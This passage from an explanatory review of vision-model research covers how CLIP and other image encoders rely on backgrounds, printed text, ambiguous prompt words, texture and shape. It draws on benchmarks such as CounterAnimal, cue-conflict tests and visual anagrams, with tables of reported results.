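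Rare words are especially useful for matching an image to its caption. In a batch of 4,096 captions, 40 might mention fish, but perhaps only one names Willow Lake. Recognising a fish lowers the loss for that caption's image from 8.3 to 3.7 (ln 40), while recognising the lake, or reading its name on a sign, lowers it to zero. Captions often repeat words visible in the picture, such as a shop's name or a book's title, so an encoder can lower its loss by learning to read.

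The colour of the angler's jacket can help a model match two crops of the same photograph, but it helps match the photograph to a caption only if the caption mentions the colour or something that tends to occur with it. The model can therefore learn shortcuts from things the caption doesn't mention. For example, recognising water helps it match photographs to a caption that says only "tench", as long as photographs of tench usually contain water.

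Some of CLIP's internal features seem to follow the content of captions. In *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) generated images that strongly activated individual features and compared them with the ImageNet photographs that activated the same features most. In CLIP, they found features for visual content described by adjectives and prepositions, a feature that responded to many scenes connected with music, and one that responded to morbid scenes. Models trained only on images had simpler features, for physical objects and shapes. These visualisations show what the encoder represents, but not which features decide a label.

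### Why the wording of a prompt matters

In zero-shot classification, the representation of each prompt serves as a classifier's weights. When the image and prompt representations are scaled to length 1, their cosine similarity is a sum of the numbers in the image representation, weighted by the numbers in the prompt representation. A linear probe learns such weights from labelled images, whereas CLIP computes them from the words of the prompt, so rewording the prompt changes the classifier.

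This causes trouble when a word has several meanings. The word "crane" appears in captions of birds and of building machinery, so training tends to place it near both. In a simplified representation with only two numbers, a photograph of the bird might be at (1, 0), a photograph of the machine at (0, 1) and the word "crane" at (0.71, 0.71). The word then has a similarity of 0.71 to both photographs. If the prompt "crane, a bird" moves the text to (0.95, 0.31), its similarity is 0.95 to the bird and 0.31 to the machine.

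Extra words in the prompt can therefore correct an error without retraining, but only if the problem lies in the text. If the image encoder represents tench and water in nearly the same way, no prompt can fully separate them.

### Four types of failure in CLIP's components

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, searched for unexpected cues that CLIP uses. They first trained a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each of CLIP's image representations as a sum of at most 64 components from a list of 30,000. Each component ideally stands for one recognisable thing, such as red plumage or a printed letter.

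They then estimated how much each component contributed to the similarity between an image and a class name. If *a* is the component's activity and *y* is the similarity, its relevance is:

R = a × ∂y/∂a

A component's relevance is its activity multiplied by its gradient, which approximates how far the similarity would fall if the component were switched off. With an activity of 2 and a gradient of 0.01, the relevance is 0.02. To check the scores, Dreyer and colleagues switched off components in order of relevance, and the similarity fell much faster than when they used a random order.

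To find failures, the researchers calculated each component's average relevance for real images of a class. They then looked at images of other things that CLIP placed unusually close to the class name. If a component's relevance was more than three standard deviations above its average in enough of these images, they flagged the component and inspected the images by hand. For example, suppose a component for steel lattices has an average relevance of 0.001 for images of the bird "crane", with a standard deviation of 0.002. A relevance of 0.02 in an image of a building site is then 9.5 standard deviations above average.

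The search turned up more than 220 failures in four groups. For each one, Dreyer and colleagues measured how well the similarity scores separated real images of the class from the misleading ones. Their measure, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen real image scores higher than a randomly chosen misleading one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also measured how much the AUC changed when they improved the prompts:

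| Type of failure | Cases | Fuller class name | Sentence templates | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous words ("crane") | 76 | +0.135 | +0.020 | +0.151 |
| Compound nouns ("Egyptian cat") | 78 | +0.060 | −0.001 | +0.055 |
| Text printed in the image | 21 | +0.068 | +0.063 | +0.117 |
| Spurious visual cues | 57 | −0.001 | −0.002 | −0.005 |

A fuller class name adds the synonyms from ImageNet's list, and a template puts the name into a phrase such as "an image of a crane". Fuller names helped most with ambiguous words. For spurious visual cues, all the changes were smaller than their standard errors. Better wording therefore fixed some failures that came from language, but had no clear effect on associations in the image encoder.

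Printed text is both a visual and a linguistic cue, so an image that contains an object's name can be close to the prompt for that object even if the object is absent. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that longer prompts help because a short printed word matches less of the prompt. They also found components for watermarks, captions inside images, car logos and electronics brands. A logo, such as one on a truck, can serve as evidence just as a printed word can.

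The study also compared the prompts with linear classifiers trained on the same CLIP representations. The prompts were more robust to spurious visual cues, but clearly worse with ambiguous words and printed text. Because the encoder was the same, the difference must come from the readout. A linear classifier for the bird "crane" learns from photographs of birds, so the word's other meaning doesn't affect it.

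The researchers' choice of test cases affects both halves of this result. They found the language failures by looking for images on which CLIP's prompts went wrong, which puts the prompts at a disadvantage. A linear classifier trained on ImageNet is at a disadvantage on the spurious cues, because they include 50 that *Spurious Features Everywhere* had found through the errors of ImageNet classifiers. The CLIP models in the study differed in size and training data, and the larger ones did better.

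A linear classifier can turn harmless information in the encoder into a shortcut. Dreyer and colleagues, for example, trained a linear classifier to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, from the representations of a CLIP model for skin images. One of its most influential components responded to a red tint. When the researchers made the images redder, the classifier's accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while its accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. They then trained a new classifier on representations with random changes along the "red" direction. The same tint lowered the new classifier's accuracy on melanomas by only about 5 percentage points.

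### CounterAnimal

CLIP's early reputation for robustness came largely from tests on variants of ImageNet that researchers had designed around the weaknesses of ImageNet classifiers. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) instead built a test around the weaknesses of CLIP.

The researchers downloaded 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a site where people record wildlife. All the animals were ImageNet categories. They discarded unclear photographs and labelled the backgrounds of the rest with terms such as snow, grass, water or human hand. They then tested one CLIP model, a small transformer called ViT-B/32, trained on LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million image-caption pairs from the web. They kept an animal if the model's accuracy differed by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal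 they kept, photographs with the background where the model was most accurate became the easy group, and those with the background where it was least accurate became the hard group.

The resulting dataset, CounterAnimal, covers 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass. Accuracy was 87.8% for vultures against the sky and 41.8% for vultures in trees, and 56.9% for dung beetles on earth and 17.0% for those on a person's hand.

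Wang and colleagues tested many other models. This is a selection of their results with all 1,000 ImageNet names as the options, averaged over the 45 animals:

| Encoder | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M captions | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B captions | 72.9% | 48.7% | 24.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet labels | 79.8% | 64.4% | 15.5 |
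| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B captions | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B captions | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B captions | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B captions | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B captions | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |

The letters indicate the transformer's size (B is the smallest here and bigG the largest), and the number is its patch width in pixels. DFN-2B and DataComp-1B are caption collections filtered more strictly than LAION.

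Larger CLIP models generally had smaller drops. Among models trained on LAION-2B, the drop fell from 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 to 10.6 for ViT-bigG/14. More data made little difference by itself. Training on LAION-2B instead of LAION-400M, with about five times as many pairs, reduced the drop from 20.9 to 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 and from 17.6 to 16.0 for ViT-L/14. Filtering made more difference, since ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B had a drop of only 9.4 points.

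ImageNet classifiers lost less accuracy from the easy photographs to the hard ones than CLIP models with the same architecture. Higher accuracy doesn't fully explain this. A CLIP ViT-B/16 trained on DFN-2B and a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet labels both scored 85.0% on the easy photographs, but the CLIP model lost 4.4 points more on the hard ones. The two models had different training images as well as different objectives, so the objective may not explain the whole gap.

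### Does the caption loss add robustness?

To separate the effect of the loss from that of the data, Wang and colleagues analysed a simplified version of CLIP mathematically. Each example has a label of 1 or −1 and two features, one for the animal and one for the background. The animal feature has an average equal to the label and a standard deviation σ. The background feature has an average strength μ and a standard deviation *s*, and its sign matches the label with probability *p*. Both encoders are linear and are trained with a linearised contrastive loss.

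The theorem applies when *p* is close to 1, the background is less noisy than the animal, and μ is at least (σ² + 2)/2, which is at least 1. If the background then conflicts with the animal, the zero-shot error is at least 1 − Φ(κ), apart from a term that vanishes for large datasets. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and:

κ = (σ² + 2 − 2μp) / √[(1 + σ²)²σ² + (2μp − 1)²s²]

If σ = 1, *s* = 0.5, μ = 2 and *p* is almost 1, then κ = −1/2.5 = −0.4, and the model is wrong on at least 66% of images in which the cues conflict. When the cues agree, the corresponding formula gives an accuracy of at least 98%. A strong, reliable background can therefore override the animal even though the caption mentions only the animal.

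This bound applies only to the caption loss, so it doesn't show whether a classifier would do better or worse. To compare the two, Wang and colleagues built ColoredCOCO, a dataset of nine categories in which 80% of each category's training images had the same background colour. In the test images, the colours no longer matched the categories. The researchers continued training two CLIP models with the caption loss and trained the same image encoders as ordinary classifiers. The caption loss brought no meaningful gain in robustness, even when the captions named the background colour as well as the object, which might have been expected to help the model separate the two.

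Another version of the experiment replaced the text encoder with a perfect one, in case poor language understanding was the cause. The two kinds of training still performed similarly. These experiments are small, but they hold the training images constant, so they are better evidence about the objective than the comparison of published models. They suggest that caption matching neither prevents shortcuts nor makes them much worse.

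### What the hard photographs measure

Wang and colleagues chose CounterAnimal's photographs using backgrounds on which one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32, did badly. This alone could make other families of model look better, because they may do worst on different backgrounds. The ViT-B/32 had the largest drop in accuracy, 30.2 points. Some animals also seem to be in the dataset because of that model's peculiarities. For example, a ViT-B/16 trained on the same captions recognised 75.7% of the easy beavers and 85.0% of the hard ones.

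Wang and colleagues intended the dataset to target CLIP, and they give several reasons to think its backgrounds matter for models other than the one used to select them. The average drop appears in all the capable CLIP models they tested. It also persists when they average 80 prompts instead of using one, although the drop for the selecting model shrinks to 23.5 points. They take this as a sign that the selection overfitted the prompt more than the model. They also searched a LAION collection for images of the animals and counted the backgrounds. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 animals they list. For polar bears, they counted 17 images with snow and one with grass.

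Their most informative check was to repeat the whole procedure with an ImageNet ResNet-50 as the selecting model. On the new dataset, CounterAnimal-I, CLIP models generally had smaller drops than ImageNet classifiers. ViT-B/16, which had not selected the photographs for either dataset, shows the reversal:

| ViT-B/16 trained on | CounterAnimal | CounterAnimal-I | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels | 10.0 | 18.4 | 14.2 |
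| LAION-2B captions | 20.0 | 16.5 | 18.3 |
| DFN-2B captions | 14.4 | 14.6 | 14.5 |

This supports the view that each family has its own spurious backgrounds. CounterAnimal therefore can't show which family relies on backgrounds more, since the ranking depends on which model was used to choose the photographs. The averages correct for this only roughly, because the selection may have been stricter in one dataset than in the other. They suggest that a CLIP model trained on well-filtered captions is about as robust as an ImageNet classifier of the same design.

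A second difficulty is that the hard photographs may be harder for reasons other than their backgrounds. A flamingo against the sky is probably flying, for example, so its outline differs from that of a flamingo standing in water. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, tested this by outlining the objects in each photograph with a segmentation model, replacing everything else with grey and cropping the image around the animal. If backgrounds caused the whole difference, it should have disappeared, but for a CLIP ViT-L/14 it shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points.

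In that test, the researchers picked the outline that gave the correct label the highest probability, which isn't possible in ordinary use. Picking the outline without using the label gave a similar gap of 8.8 points. Backgrounds could therefore explain up to about 6.5 of the 15 points, though cropping also enlarges the animal, which may help the hard group more. With AlphaCLIP, a variant that takes the outline as an extra input, the gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. But AlphaCLIP still receives the background pixels, so this small drop is weaker evidence that backgrounds don't matter.

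Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, found an even smaller role for backgrounds. Their method groups similar patches of an image, blocks CLIP from using each group in turn, and records how far the image's similarity to the predicted label falls. They counted an error as background-driven if the most influential regions lay mainly outside the object. For errors based on the object, they used a language model to judge whether the predicted and correct categories looked alike, as a jaguar and a cheetah do.

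A CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Background-driven errors made up 6.2% of the easy group's errors and 7.3% of the hard group's. That is 2.0% of all easy photographs and 3.4% of all hard ones, so these errors account for 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rate between the two groups. Confusion between similar categories was much more common, making up 60.4% of errors across the dataset.

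This method probably underestimates the effect of backgrounds. Suppose CLIP recognises a polar bear on snow but calls the same bear on grass a brown bear. The map for "brown bear" may highlight the animal, so the error counts as confusion between similar categories, even though a snowy background would have prevented it. A map of the evidence for the wrong label can't show that evidence for the right one is missing. Masking does capture this dependence on the background, which may be why Rubinstein and colleagues found a larger effect.

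Agarwal and colleagues also built a dataset called COVAR. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet categories and used an image-editing model to give each one 20 different backgrounds. They then varied the size, viewpoint, position and orientation, producing 396,000 images in total. Changing only the background lowered a CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy by 23.8 points on average, with almost no effect in some categories and a drop of more than 50 points in others. Part of the drop may have come from the editing itself, which could have altered the objects or left visible traces.

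On the images with new backgrounds, 17 of the 18 CLIP variants tested made more errors from confusing similar categories than from the background. Backgrounds caused 14% to 36% of errors, depending on the variant. This share rose for every variant when the researchers made the object smaller, reaching 51% for one. Unlike CounterAnimal's drops, it didn't shrink with model size. For three models trained on LAION-2B, from ViT-L/14 to ViT-bigG/14, it was 16.9%, 16.4% and 17.8%, although the larger models made fewer errors in total.

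### Matching regions with phrases

CLIP's loss compares whole images with whole captions. In CLIP's transformer versions, the loss uses only the class token's final output to represent the image, so it doesn't directly require an image patch showing a fish to match the word "fish". Region-level training adds that requirement.

Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2021) reported in *RegionCLIP* that a CLIP model classified 60% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 19% of the objects that annotators had boxed in LVIS, a detection dataset with a similar number of categories. Boxed objects are often smaller and less clear than the subject of a photograph, so training to match images with captions may not explain the whole difference.

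Their method collects the names of objects from captions and turns each into a sentence such as "A photo of a kite". Another model proposes regions that may contain objects, and the original CLIP assigns each region the closest sentence. A new image encoder then learns from three losses:

L = L_region + L_distillation + L_image

The first loss is contrastive and pulls each region towards its assigned sentence and away from the sentences for other regions. The second makes the new encoder's probabilities for each region resemble the original CLIP's. The third is the usual loss for whole images and captions. On objects that the detector's training had not covered, the method improved on the best earlier results by 3.8 points of average precision on COCO and by 2.2 points on LVIS, where the measure was stricter.

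Under the ordinary loss, the model can use the water, the fish or both to match a whole image to a caption such as "a tench at Willow Lake". The region loss requires a separate match for each, so if the original CLIP assigns "lake" to the water, the water region's embedding has to move away from "tench". The surroundings can still contribute, as in two-stage detectors. Zhong and colleagues regard this as an advantage because context helps to recognise objects.

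Zhao and colleagues use phrases from the captions to find image regions. Their method extracts "dog", "black car" and "traffic lights" from "a dog in a black car waiting for traffic lights". For each phrase, it makes a heat map with Grad-ECLIP and averages the patch features, giving more weight to the brighter patches. Training then pulls this average towards the phrase and away from other phrases in the batch.

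Not every phrase describes something visible, so the method weights each phrase by the highest value in its heat map. For "Beer and bananas are prepared for dinner on Tuesday", the weights are 0.21 for "bananas", 0.11 for "beer", 0.04 for "dinner" and 0.02 for "Tuesday". The ordinary caption loss does not weight phrases this way, and it rewards any cue that helps match the whole sentence, including cues correlated with the word "Tuesday". Zhao and colleagues report better detection and segmentation, with no loss of performance on whole images.

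Both methods take their training targets from the original CLIP, so they can inherit its shortcuts. If CLIP's heat map for "tench" falls on the angler's hands, the new loss pulls the features of the hands towards "tench". The model could then locate the wrong evidence more precisely. Boxes drawn by people avoid this problem because they specify which pixels the label refers to.

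## Shape, texture and colour across training objectives

A model that responds to the fish rather than the angler may be using the fish's outline, scales or colour. Researchers have devised several tests to separate these cues, but their results differ on which models use shape.

### Cats with elephant skin

The best-known test comes from Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make cue-conflict images such as a cat with elephant skin. According to Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (2019), people who saw hundreds of these images labelled them by shape almost every time, while four image classifiers tended to label them by texture.

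Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) reached a similar conclusion in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*. They tested VGG-19, a convolutional network (CNN), on 40 silhouettes, each filled with the surface of another object, and its first choice matched the shape for only five. The network seemed to depend more on shape for manufactured objects and more on texture for animals. The idea that CNNs trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture then became a standard account of how machine vision differs from human vision.

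The cue-conflict images combine 16 categories of shape with 16 categories of texture, and in 1,120 of them the two cues belong to different categories. Suppose a network assigns 151 of these images to the shape's category, 540 to the texture's category and 429 to some other category. Its shape bias is 151 / (151 + 540), or 21.9%, because the measure leaves out the 429.

### Shape bias under six kinds of training

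Those are roughly the counts for a ResNet-50 that Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020) tested in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They compared networks of the same design that had learned from different objectives. For each network, they froze the convolutional layers and trained a new readout on ImageNet labels. The ResNet-50 results were:

| Training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
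|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 13.5% | 48.2% | 21.9% | 75.8% |
| Labels, with SimCLR's image alterations | 23.1% | 34.0% | 40.4% | 76.3% |
| SimCLR | 17.3% | 29.4% | 37.0% | 69.2% |
| Rotation | 14.2% | 29.8% | 32.3% | 44.4% |
| BigBiGAN | 17.7% | 37.7% | 31.9% | 55.4% |
| Exemplar | 7.5% | 44.7% | 14.4% | 41.8% |

In the rotation task, the network predicts whether a photograph has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. BigBiGAN trains an encoder together with a network that generates images. The exemplar method, like SimCLR, trains the network to give altered copies of the same photograph similar representations, but it uses a different loss and different alterations.

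Three of the self-supervised objectives lowered texture bias compared with ordinary training on labels, and one raised it. The order was similar in AlexNet, an older and shallower network, where shape bias was 29.8% with labels, 29.9% with the exemplar method and 47.0% with rotation. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith suggest that rotation discourages reliance on texture because many textures look the same at every angle, so they don't help the network predict the rotation.

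However, the rotation-trained ResNet-50 named the shape only slightly more often than the one trained on labels. Its shape bias was higher mainly because it named the texture much less often. If only the texture answers had changed, shape bias would still have risen from 21.9% to 31.2%, about nine tenths of the actual increase. A model can therefore score higher on this test by getting worse at recognising textures.

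SimCLR's higher shape bias seems to come from its image alterations rather than its loss. A supervised classifier trained with the same crops, colour changes and blurring had a shape bias of 40.4%, slightly above SimCLR's 37.0%.

The comparison between training objectives also depends on the readout. In the supplement to *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, the researchers classified each cue-conflict image by its nearest neighbours among the other cue-conflict images. Of the answers that matched only one of the two cues, 31% matched shape for the BigBiGAN encoder and 7% for the rotation encoder. The two encoders had almost the same shape bias with trained readouts.

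### Noise, crops and unused shape information

Changing the training images had a larger effect than changing the objective. In the same supplement, adding random noise to about half of the training images raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 25.2% to 42.2% when the network was trained on crops of the centre of each photograph. With the usual random crops, it rose from 19.5% to 30.7%.

Training on random crops favours texture. A crop can cover as little as 8% of a photograph, and one that small may show a cat's fur without its outline. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith combined larger crops with colour changes, blur, noise and longer training, and shape bias rose from 19.5% to 62.2%. The share of answers that matched the shape also rose, from 11.7% to 38.3%, so the increase in shape bias did not come only from worse recognition of texture. ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

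Shape bias changed by 43 percentage points even though the architecture and the objective stayed the same. The five objectives in the table differ by at most 23 points, and part of that difference comes from SimCLR's image augmentations.

The researchers also found that CNNs can learn shape easily when the task requires it. They used pictures of a large letter built from small copies of another letter, and trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to name either the large letter or the small one. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one.

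Even texture-biased classifiers contain a lot of information about shape. One ResNet-50 named the shape in 15.7% of cue-conflict images, but a linear classifier trained on the output of its last convolutional layer identified the shape in 66.2% (chance was 6.25%). In AlexNet's convolutional layers, shape was easier to decode than texture. Decoding accuracy for shape fell in later layers of both networks, so some of the information is lost before the final answer. Training on cue-conflict images gave the linear classifier an advantage, but it could only use shape information that the layer's output already contained.

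*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) has similar evidence from newer networks. It splits a network's representation into a part for content and a part for style, then uses each part to match silhouettes with drawings of the same objects' edges. The content part matched them much better. Like the linear classifier's result, this is evidence about the representation, not the labels.

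### Removing one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that the cue-conflict test can't show what a network relies on, because a network may classify images by the more noticeable cue without needing it.

They also criticise the images. Style transfer copies colours and pieces of outline along with the texture, so an answer counted as "texture" may be a response to local shape. It also covers the background with the texture, which favours texture in networks that average evidence over the whole image. In the human experiments, people answered by clicking icons showing object outlines, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

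An earlier result adds to the doubt about the human scores. The supplement to *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that when people were told to go by texture, they named it correctly in only 14.2% of the images. People may therefore have chosen the shape partly because they couldn't recognise the texture.

Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time in 800 photographs from 16 everyday categories. They cut each photograph into nine tiles and shuffled them to disrupt global shape, and did the same with 36 smaller tiles to disrupt local shape. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose from a written list of categories. No one saw more than one version of the same photograph.

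The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and some of the models kept:

| | Nine tiles shuffled | 36 tiles shuffled | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a newer CNN) | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
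| ViT (transformer) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| DeiT (transformer) | 93.8% | 73.0% | 92.6% | 96.9% |
| CLIP (transformer) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 did badly with shuffled tiles and well after smoothing, the opposite of what we would expect from a network that relied mainly on texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias.

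The comparison between shape and texture is uneven, though, because the alterations differ in strength. By the researchers' measures, shuffling 36 tiles left about 18% of the shape information in a sample of photographs, while almost the same smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture. The ResNet-50 might have lost much more than a fifth of its accuracy if all the texture had been removed. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between tiles. The researchers acknowledge that suppression is incomplete and can introduce artefacts.

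The choice of photographs may also matter. Most were the ones that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, and such clear photographs may contain several cues that are each enough to identify the label. The experiment shows that these CNNs can often still classify images correctly with much less texture, but it doesn't establish how important texture is compared with shape.

The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture but were trained differently. With 36 shuffled tiles, the one with modern training kept 62% of its accuracy, while the other kept only 28%. Of the models in the table, CLIP came closest to people on all four alterations, which Burgert and colleagues suggest is an effect of learning from captions. But DeiT, a transformer of the same size that learned from labels, was within three points of CLIP on every alteration. The study included no purely self-supervised model, so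 it doesn't show how that kind of training compares.

Colour made little difference for most models on everyday photographs. Burgert and colleagues used the same basic procedure to train ResNet-50s from scratch on medical images and on aerial and satellite images. Removing colour substantially lowered accuracy on most of the medical datasets, while the aerial and satellite models depended more on texture than the others did. Training on labels therefore doesn't produce a fixed ranking of shape, texture and colour. Classifiers learn to use the properties that distinguish their classes, such as colour for skin lesions and texture for fields.

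### The same pieces in two arrangements

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models recognise an object from the arrangement of its parts, which neither shape bias nor suppression measures directly. The test uses pairs of images made from the same 16 square pieces, arranged to form, for example, a wolf in one image and an elephant in the other.

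The researchers made each pair with a diffusion model, which generates an image by gradually removing noise. At each step, the model estimated how to make one arrangement look more like a wolf and the other more like an elephant, and the procedure combined the two estimates. All the objects have the same black paint texture on a grey background.

The configural shape score is the share of pairs for which a model names both images correctly:

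score = (pairs with both images correct) / (all pairs)

A model that responds to the pieces but not their arrangement gives both images the same label. It can be right about at most one of them, so it scores zero. Random guessing among the nine categories scores 1/81, or about 1.2%.

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained models. The highest scores came from transformers trained by self-supervision or on captions, especially DINOv2, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and EVA-CLIP (the last three learn from captions). These are some of the scores:

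| Model | Training | Configural shape score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | labels | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | labels | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | self-supervised | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | captions | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | captions | 77.8% |

The ViT-B/16 and the SigLIP model had similar ImageNet accuracy, at 76.4% and 75.0%, so this accuracy did not predict the 54-point gap between them. The best models came close to human performance.

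A model could conceivably pass by using the small patterns that form where two pieces meet. To check this, the researchers tested BagNets, Brendel and Bethge's patch-scoring classifiers, which can recognise many ImageNet photographs but can't combine information across distant parts of an image. The BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, so local patterns are not enough to pass the test.

Training on images with randomised textures or small adversarial changes makes a model follow texture less. Both methods raised shape bias considerably but had little effect on recognition of the anagrams. Across all the models, the correlation between shape bias and the configural shape score was 0.64. A model with a high shape bias may therefore be poor at combining parts into a whole.

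Doshi and colleagues studied how DINOv2-B/14 combines information across patches by restricting its attention. The model divides each image into a 16 by 16 grid of patches. In one layer at a time, they let each patch take information only from patches within a distance of one or two, or only from patches farther away. The class token could still take information from every patch. Blocking distant patches greatly lowered the configural shape score, most of all in the middle layers, while blocking nearby ones had little effect. The label-trained ViT-B/16 depended less on distant patches.

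A comparison of representations pointed to the same layers. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP G/14, two images made from the same pieces had more similar representations than two different images of a wolf. The object's category began to matter just past the middle of the network, and by the last layers the shared pieces made no difference. In ResNet-50, sharing pieces made two images' representations more similar than sharing a category did, even in the final layer.

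Doshi and colleagues attribute the high scores to objectives that require parts of an image to agree with the whole. DINOv2, for example, is trained to match small crops of an image to large ones. A caption describes the whole scene, so an encoder trained on captions has to connect information from different places. Doshi and colleagues argue that filling in hidden pixels, as a masked autoencoder does, isn't enough by itself. Park and colleagues similarly found that a model trained to match crops relied more on shape than one trained to reconstruct patches.

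But the architecture could account for some of the difference. The standard ViT-B/16 learns a separate code for each position in the image. Versions that encode the relative positions of patches scored between 38.9% and 52.8%, even though they also learned from labels. The best of them closed more than three quarters of the gap between the standard version and DINOv2-B/14.

Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that texture bias comes from the architecture of purely feed-forward convolutional networks, and that more data or augmentation won't remove it. If "shape" is measured by a model's answers on cue-conflict images, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith's ResNet-50, with a shape bias of 62.2%, is evidence against this. The label-trained ResNet-50's low configural score fits Kayyam's view better. But the highest-scoring transformers in the comparison above also had different training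 objectives, so the comparison doesn't show that CNNs can't learn how parts are arranged.

### CLIP during training

The balance between cues can change during training even when the objective stays the same. Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, followed an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 from random weights to epoch 65. For each cue-conflict image, they compared its similarity to a sentence naming the shape with its similarity to a sentence naming the texture.

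The CLIP model was strongly biased towards texture early in training, and this bias gradually decreased. Its zero-shot accuracy on small photographs rose throughout training, and the model also became less sensitive to noise after the early epochs. The researchers conclude that CLIP first learns simple visual features and later learns more abstract ones based on shape.

Unlike the usual test, their method gives the model only two sentences to choose from, one for the shape and one for the texture. This difference matters most for a weak model. Suppose an image of a cat with elephant skin has a similarity of 0.20 to "cat", 0.22 to "elephant" and 0.30 to "bottle". The usual test would exclude the image because the model's answer, "bottle", matches neither cue. Their method counts it as a texture answer because "elephant" scores higher than "cat". Early scores can therefore reflect small differences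 between two labels that the model would never have chosen.

The early preference for texture may not be specific to training on captions. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith found that texture answers also peaked very early and then declined in a CNN trained on ImageNet labels. Texture may be easier to learn in both cases. If two models have trained for different lengths of time, a difference in their shape bias could therefore come from training length instead of the objective.

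### Silhouettes and broken outlines

A study led by Biyu He of New York University compared people with more than 200 networks that varied widely in design and training. It appeared in *iScience* on 17 September 2026, according to *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* (Voss, 2026). According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), the researchers altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories in three main ways. Some became solid black silhouettes. Others showed only a texture, such as fur, with no recognisable outline. In a third group, many small copies of the object filled the image, which kept the object's internal details but removed its usual overall outline.

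None of the networks fully reproduced the human pattern of results across these conditions, and all of them did worse than people when only the silhouette was available. This is a stronger result than the 2018 comparison with four networks, and it doesn't depend on putting two cues in conflict. But it doesn't show which training objective most reduces the gap between networks and people.

Broken outlines are also hard for networks. Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, describe a test in which 50 people and 1,038 networks had to identify everyday objects from fragments of their outlines. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* reports that people remained highly accurate even when the outlines were very fragmented, while most networks often performed near chance.

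Differences between the tasks may explain why these results seem to conflict with the near-human scores on anagrams. An anagram contains internal detail as well as an outline, and the model has to use the arrangement of its parts. A silhouette has no internal detail, and a fragmented drawing requires the viewer to join separate lines. A model could be good at relating visible parts and still fail when most of the parts are missing.

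*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) points out that shading, shadows and internal contours convey shape in addition to the outline, especially from unusual viewpoints. It uses 120,000 images of objects with substituted textures, seen from many angles, and still describes networks as more biased towards texture than people are.

### Can objectives be ranked by their use of shape?

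The tests agree on a few comparisons. Models trained on captions do better than label-trained transformers of similar size on both the suppression test and the anagrams. Their advantage ranges from about three points for CLIP over DeiT with 36 shuffled tiles to 54 points for SigLIP over a standard ViT on the anagrams. The tests also partly agree that matching crops encourages the use of overall shape more than reconstructing patches does.

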